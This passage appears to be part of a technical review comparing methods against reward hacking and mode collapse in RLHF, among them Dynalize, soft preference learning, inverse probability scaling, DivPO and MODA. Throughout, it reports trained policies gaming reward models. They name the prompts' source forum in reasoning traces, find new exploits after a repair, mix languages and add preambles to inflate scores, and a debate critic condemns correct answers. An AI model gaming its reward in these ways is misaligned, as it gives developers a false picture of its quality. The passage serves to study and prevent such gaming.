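| Task | Training | Peak | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

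Dynalize raised the peak and reduced the later decline, which is more than Adv-RM achieved in its simulated test. Its policies also ended with lower reward-model scores, which is expected if some of the ordinary policy's score came from exploits. Without penalties, habits spread even to text that the reward model did not score. In the story task, the share of reasoning traces naming the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

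The evaluation relies on language models throughout, and the same one, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models re-rate the counselling conversations, and the advantage remained. But the reward model in that task had learned from psychologists' preferences, which the penalties partly override with a language model's idea of good counselling. Some penalties are debatable, such as the one for reassuring a patient that an exercise will not be a burden, and only clinicians could confirm that the new replies are better.

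Baldo and colleagues also ran the closest available test of repairing the reward model instead. They supplemented the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 pairs in which one answer showed a penalised habit and the other did not. The retrained model predicted held-out preferences about as well as before (78.6% against 78.5%), but a new policy still hacked it, mostly through different habits. This supports the worry that the policy will find another exploit after a one-off repair. The experiment did not test Adv-RM, which trains an attacker to search for errors and repeats the repair.

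### Whether adapting penalties are an adversary

Dynalize's proposer is not an adversary, if an adversary is a model whose objective opposes the policy's. Nobody trains the proposer, and it gets no reward for lowering the policy's reward. It is prompted to ignore genuine good qualities and to return an empty list if it finds no new exploit. A debate critic, by contrast, gets more reward whenever the solver gets less, and learned to condemn correct answers for that reason. Dynalize does resemble an auditor that never stops learning, because its list of exploits and the policy change in response to each other.

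The proposer has no incentive to bluff and does not become unstable through training, but it also does not get better at finding exploits. It can react only to habits that already appear in several answers. The judge that applies the list is another fixed model that a policy might learn to fool.

The penalties affect variety only indirectly. They removed habits that had made replies to different patients sound alike, and Dynalize's largest gain was on the part of the counselling benchmark that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure. But the judge reads one answer at a time, so a good joke that the policy tells everyone would trigger a penalty only if the proposer objected to that particular joke.

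### Giving variety its own weight

The remaining remedies target mode collapse. The simplest, soft preference learning by Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, α for the entropy term and β for the term that rewards answers likely under the reference model. The optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the answer to its only alternative. When α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. The table applies the formula with β = 0.1 and a reference model split evenly between the two answers. The middle column shows what happens to the minority answer in the 60/40 example, and the last column shows what happens to a bad answer that only 10% of raters prefer.

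| α | Share of an answer that 40% prefer | Share of an answer that 10% prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 1.7% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |

At α = 0.5, the minority's answer survives and the bad one is rare. At α = 1, the policy reproduces people's preferences exactly, including their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues found the best results between these settings and ordinary training. In their geometry example, at α = 0.2, 16 attempts include the minority's method at least once 86% of the time, up from 24%.

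Raising β cannot achieve the same thing if the reference model is skewed. If the reference model gives the popular answer 80% of the time, ordinary RLHF with β = 1 increases that share. Soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 reduces it to 63%, because it weakens the reference model's influence and strengthens the entropy term.

Developers can train this objective without reinforcement learning by making a small change to the DPO loss. The objective amounts to raising the temperature of the DPO policy over whole answers instead of single tokens. Ordinary sampling at a high temperature adds randomness at every token, and the errors accumulate. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a two-sentence story about a doctor sampled at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of code. Scaling whole answers preserves their ranking by likelihood.

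A larger α also reduces the effect of an undeservedly high score. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by 0.5 points is 148 times as likely as an equally good, correctly scored answer under ordinary RLHF, but only 12 times as likely with α = 0.2. A larger α reduces the effect of real differences in quality at the same rate, so it does not cure reward hacking.

### Paying less for common answers

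Sinha and colleagues attack the feedback loop in which common answers get larger updates. Their inverse probability scaling divides each answer's reward by the probability that the policy gives it, which cancels the advantage of being common. Training then settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward:

π(y) = r(y) / (sum of the rewards of all answers)

With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the policy in the 60/40 example gives the answers 60% and 40% of the time. But reward models trained on preferences do not produce such numbers. With scores of 0.405 and 0, the policy would always give the popular answer. Adding ten points to both scores, which changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry model, would reduce that answer's share to 51%. Using e^r as the reward restores the 60/40 split in both cases, but Sinha and colleagues did not test their method on preference rewards.

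A reward-proportional policy also does poorly when there are many mediocre answers. If one answer earns 1.0 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the policy gives the best answer only 9% of the time. Verifiable rewards of 0 and 1 avoid this, because wrong answers earn nothing.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on graded rewards as well as on answers that are simply valid or invalid. In a molecule-design task with rewards between 0 and 1, it found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for an established method. In HypoSpace, a benchmark where answers are either valid or invalid, a model must find as many hypotheses as possible that fit some observations. On three kinds of problem, the model trained with the method found 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid hypotheses, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. FlowRL, an earlier method meant to match the policy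 to the rewards, did about as badly as GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to FlowRL still minimising the reverse KL. Their own remedy minimises the squared difference between the policy's observed distribution and a target derived from the rewards.

Sinha and colleagues estimate an answer's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of samples. The results depend on group size and on a floor that stops rare answers from getting enormous rewards. With the best floor, recovery on the first kind of problem was 44% with groups of 16 but 26% with groups of 32. With groups of four it was 18%, barely better than GRPO.

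Counting also requires some answers to be identical. In a group of 16 stories, each text appears once, so every reward is multiplied by the same number and the correction has no effect. To use counting for stories, developers would have to decide which texts count as the same. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) aims for reward-proportional sampling in continuous outcome spaces, where exact matches do not occur either.

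GX-Chen and colleagues aim for a different target, in which all answers above a quality threshold are equally likely, and adjust the rewards so that the optimal policy reaches it. If two correct proofs have the same reward but the reference model produces one 15 times as often as the other, the rare proof needs a bonus of β · ln 15, or 0.27 points at β = 0.1. In the 60/40 example, if both answers pass the threshold, each gets 50%. The policy gains nothing by pushing a score far above the threshold, which might also discourage some reward hacking, but an overrated answer that passes gets the same share as a good one. This method produced the small gain in their drug-design test.

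### Rewarding unusual answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes the pairs that DPO learns from. Many answers to a prompt are sampled from the policy and scored by a reward model. Ordinary DPO would then contrast the best answer with the worst, but DivPO contrasts the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group with the most typical one in the low-scoring group. The setting ρ controls how far down the scale the high-scoring group reaches. In the 60/40 example, if both answers score high enough and the policy nearly always gives the popular one, DivPO prefers the rarer one.

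Lanchantin and colleagues' first test repeatedly asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to invent a person with a name, a home city and a job. The model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Across 10,000 samples, an average of 24% of the values were distinct. DPO with fresh samples at each step reduced this to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54%.

In the second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO at ρ = 30% gave 74.6% more variety than DPO and 6.4% lower quality, but quality is harder to judge here because the reward model that measured it had also selected the training pairs. On full stories built from these words, variety rose by only about 4% over DPO at similar quality, and larger gains came with lower scores.

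DivPO could encourage reward hacking. Reward models make more mistakes on unfamiliar text, so someone attacking a reward model looks for unusual answers with high scores. DivPO chooses the same kind of answer as the winner in its training pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues did not check for reward hacking with an independent measure of quality.

MODA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), gives one model six numbered roles through instructions such as "You are role 3". All six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a bonus for being far, in embedding distance, from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets no bonus if it scores below a threshold set from the reference model's own scores on that prompt.

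A diversity bonus is another proxy that a policy can exploit, so MODA needed separate penalties for long answers, language switching and formatting tricks. Without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the model mixed languages to make its answers look different. One of the trained models still learned to open with needless preambles such as "As a model...", because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers. Removing the preambles raised its quality score on NoveltyBench by 20%.

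The gains were nevertheless large. For Qwen3-8B answering without written reasoning, average embedding diversity on four open-ended benchmarks rose from 0.16 to 0.42, while DivPO reached 0.27. In ordinary single-answer use, accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Training on the bonus alone gave the highest diversity, but accuracy under the role prompts collapsed. Training on quality alone produced less varied answers than the untrained model gave with the same prompts.

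Each role's answer must differ from the others, but the roles are not adversaries. If the two most similar answers move apart, both roles can receive a larger bonus, whereas in debate one player's gain is the other's loss. Without a role number, the model behaves as usual, which suits questions with one right answer. However, many users who ask for a joke may still get the same one unless the product assigns them different roles.

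### How the remedies compare

| Method | Acts on | Tested on the other failure? | Compared with an adversarial method? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Both | Yes, in separate studies | Yes, for hacking | Less improvement from the preferences |
| POWER-DL | Hacking | No variety measure in the main results | Yes, with self-play and worst-case methods that train no opponent | Two extra settings to tune |
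| Dynalize | Hacking | Partly, through repeated habits | No | A judge checks every answer |
| Soft preference learning | Collapse | No | Not in its main experiments | Lower quality at high α |
| Inverse probability scaling | Collapse | No | No | Needs answers that can be counted |
| DivPO | Collapse | No | No | Many scored answers per prompt |
| MODA | Collapse | Partly, since the model exploited the reward | No | Six answers per prompt and hand-written penalties |

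The comparison between the KL penalty and adversarial training comes mainly from Beigi and colleagues' tests of code gaming, in which an Auditor trained on that exploit did much better than the penalty alone. The methods compared with POWER-DL included a form of self-play preference optimisation and the DPO loss with an imitation term. POWER-DL beat both on nearly every score, but neither used a trained attacker or discriminator.

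Research on collapse lacks a comparison between a discriminator and a method that simply changes the objective. Wu and colleagues compared their discriminator with a small entropy bonus, and Damani and colleagues compared theirs with training without a discriminator. Neither team tested soft preference learning or a reward for unusual answers. For hacking, nobody appears to have compared Dynalize with Adv-RM or auditing on the same reward model.

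A fair test would also give every method the same computing budget, since a developer could use the extra computation that Adv-RM needs to tune β or to judge every answer. It would have to measure the proxy reward, quality by an independent measure, and the variety of repeated answers to one prompt in the same runs, since a method can improve any one of these while making another worse.
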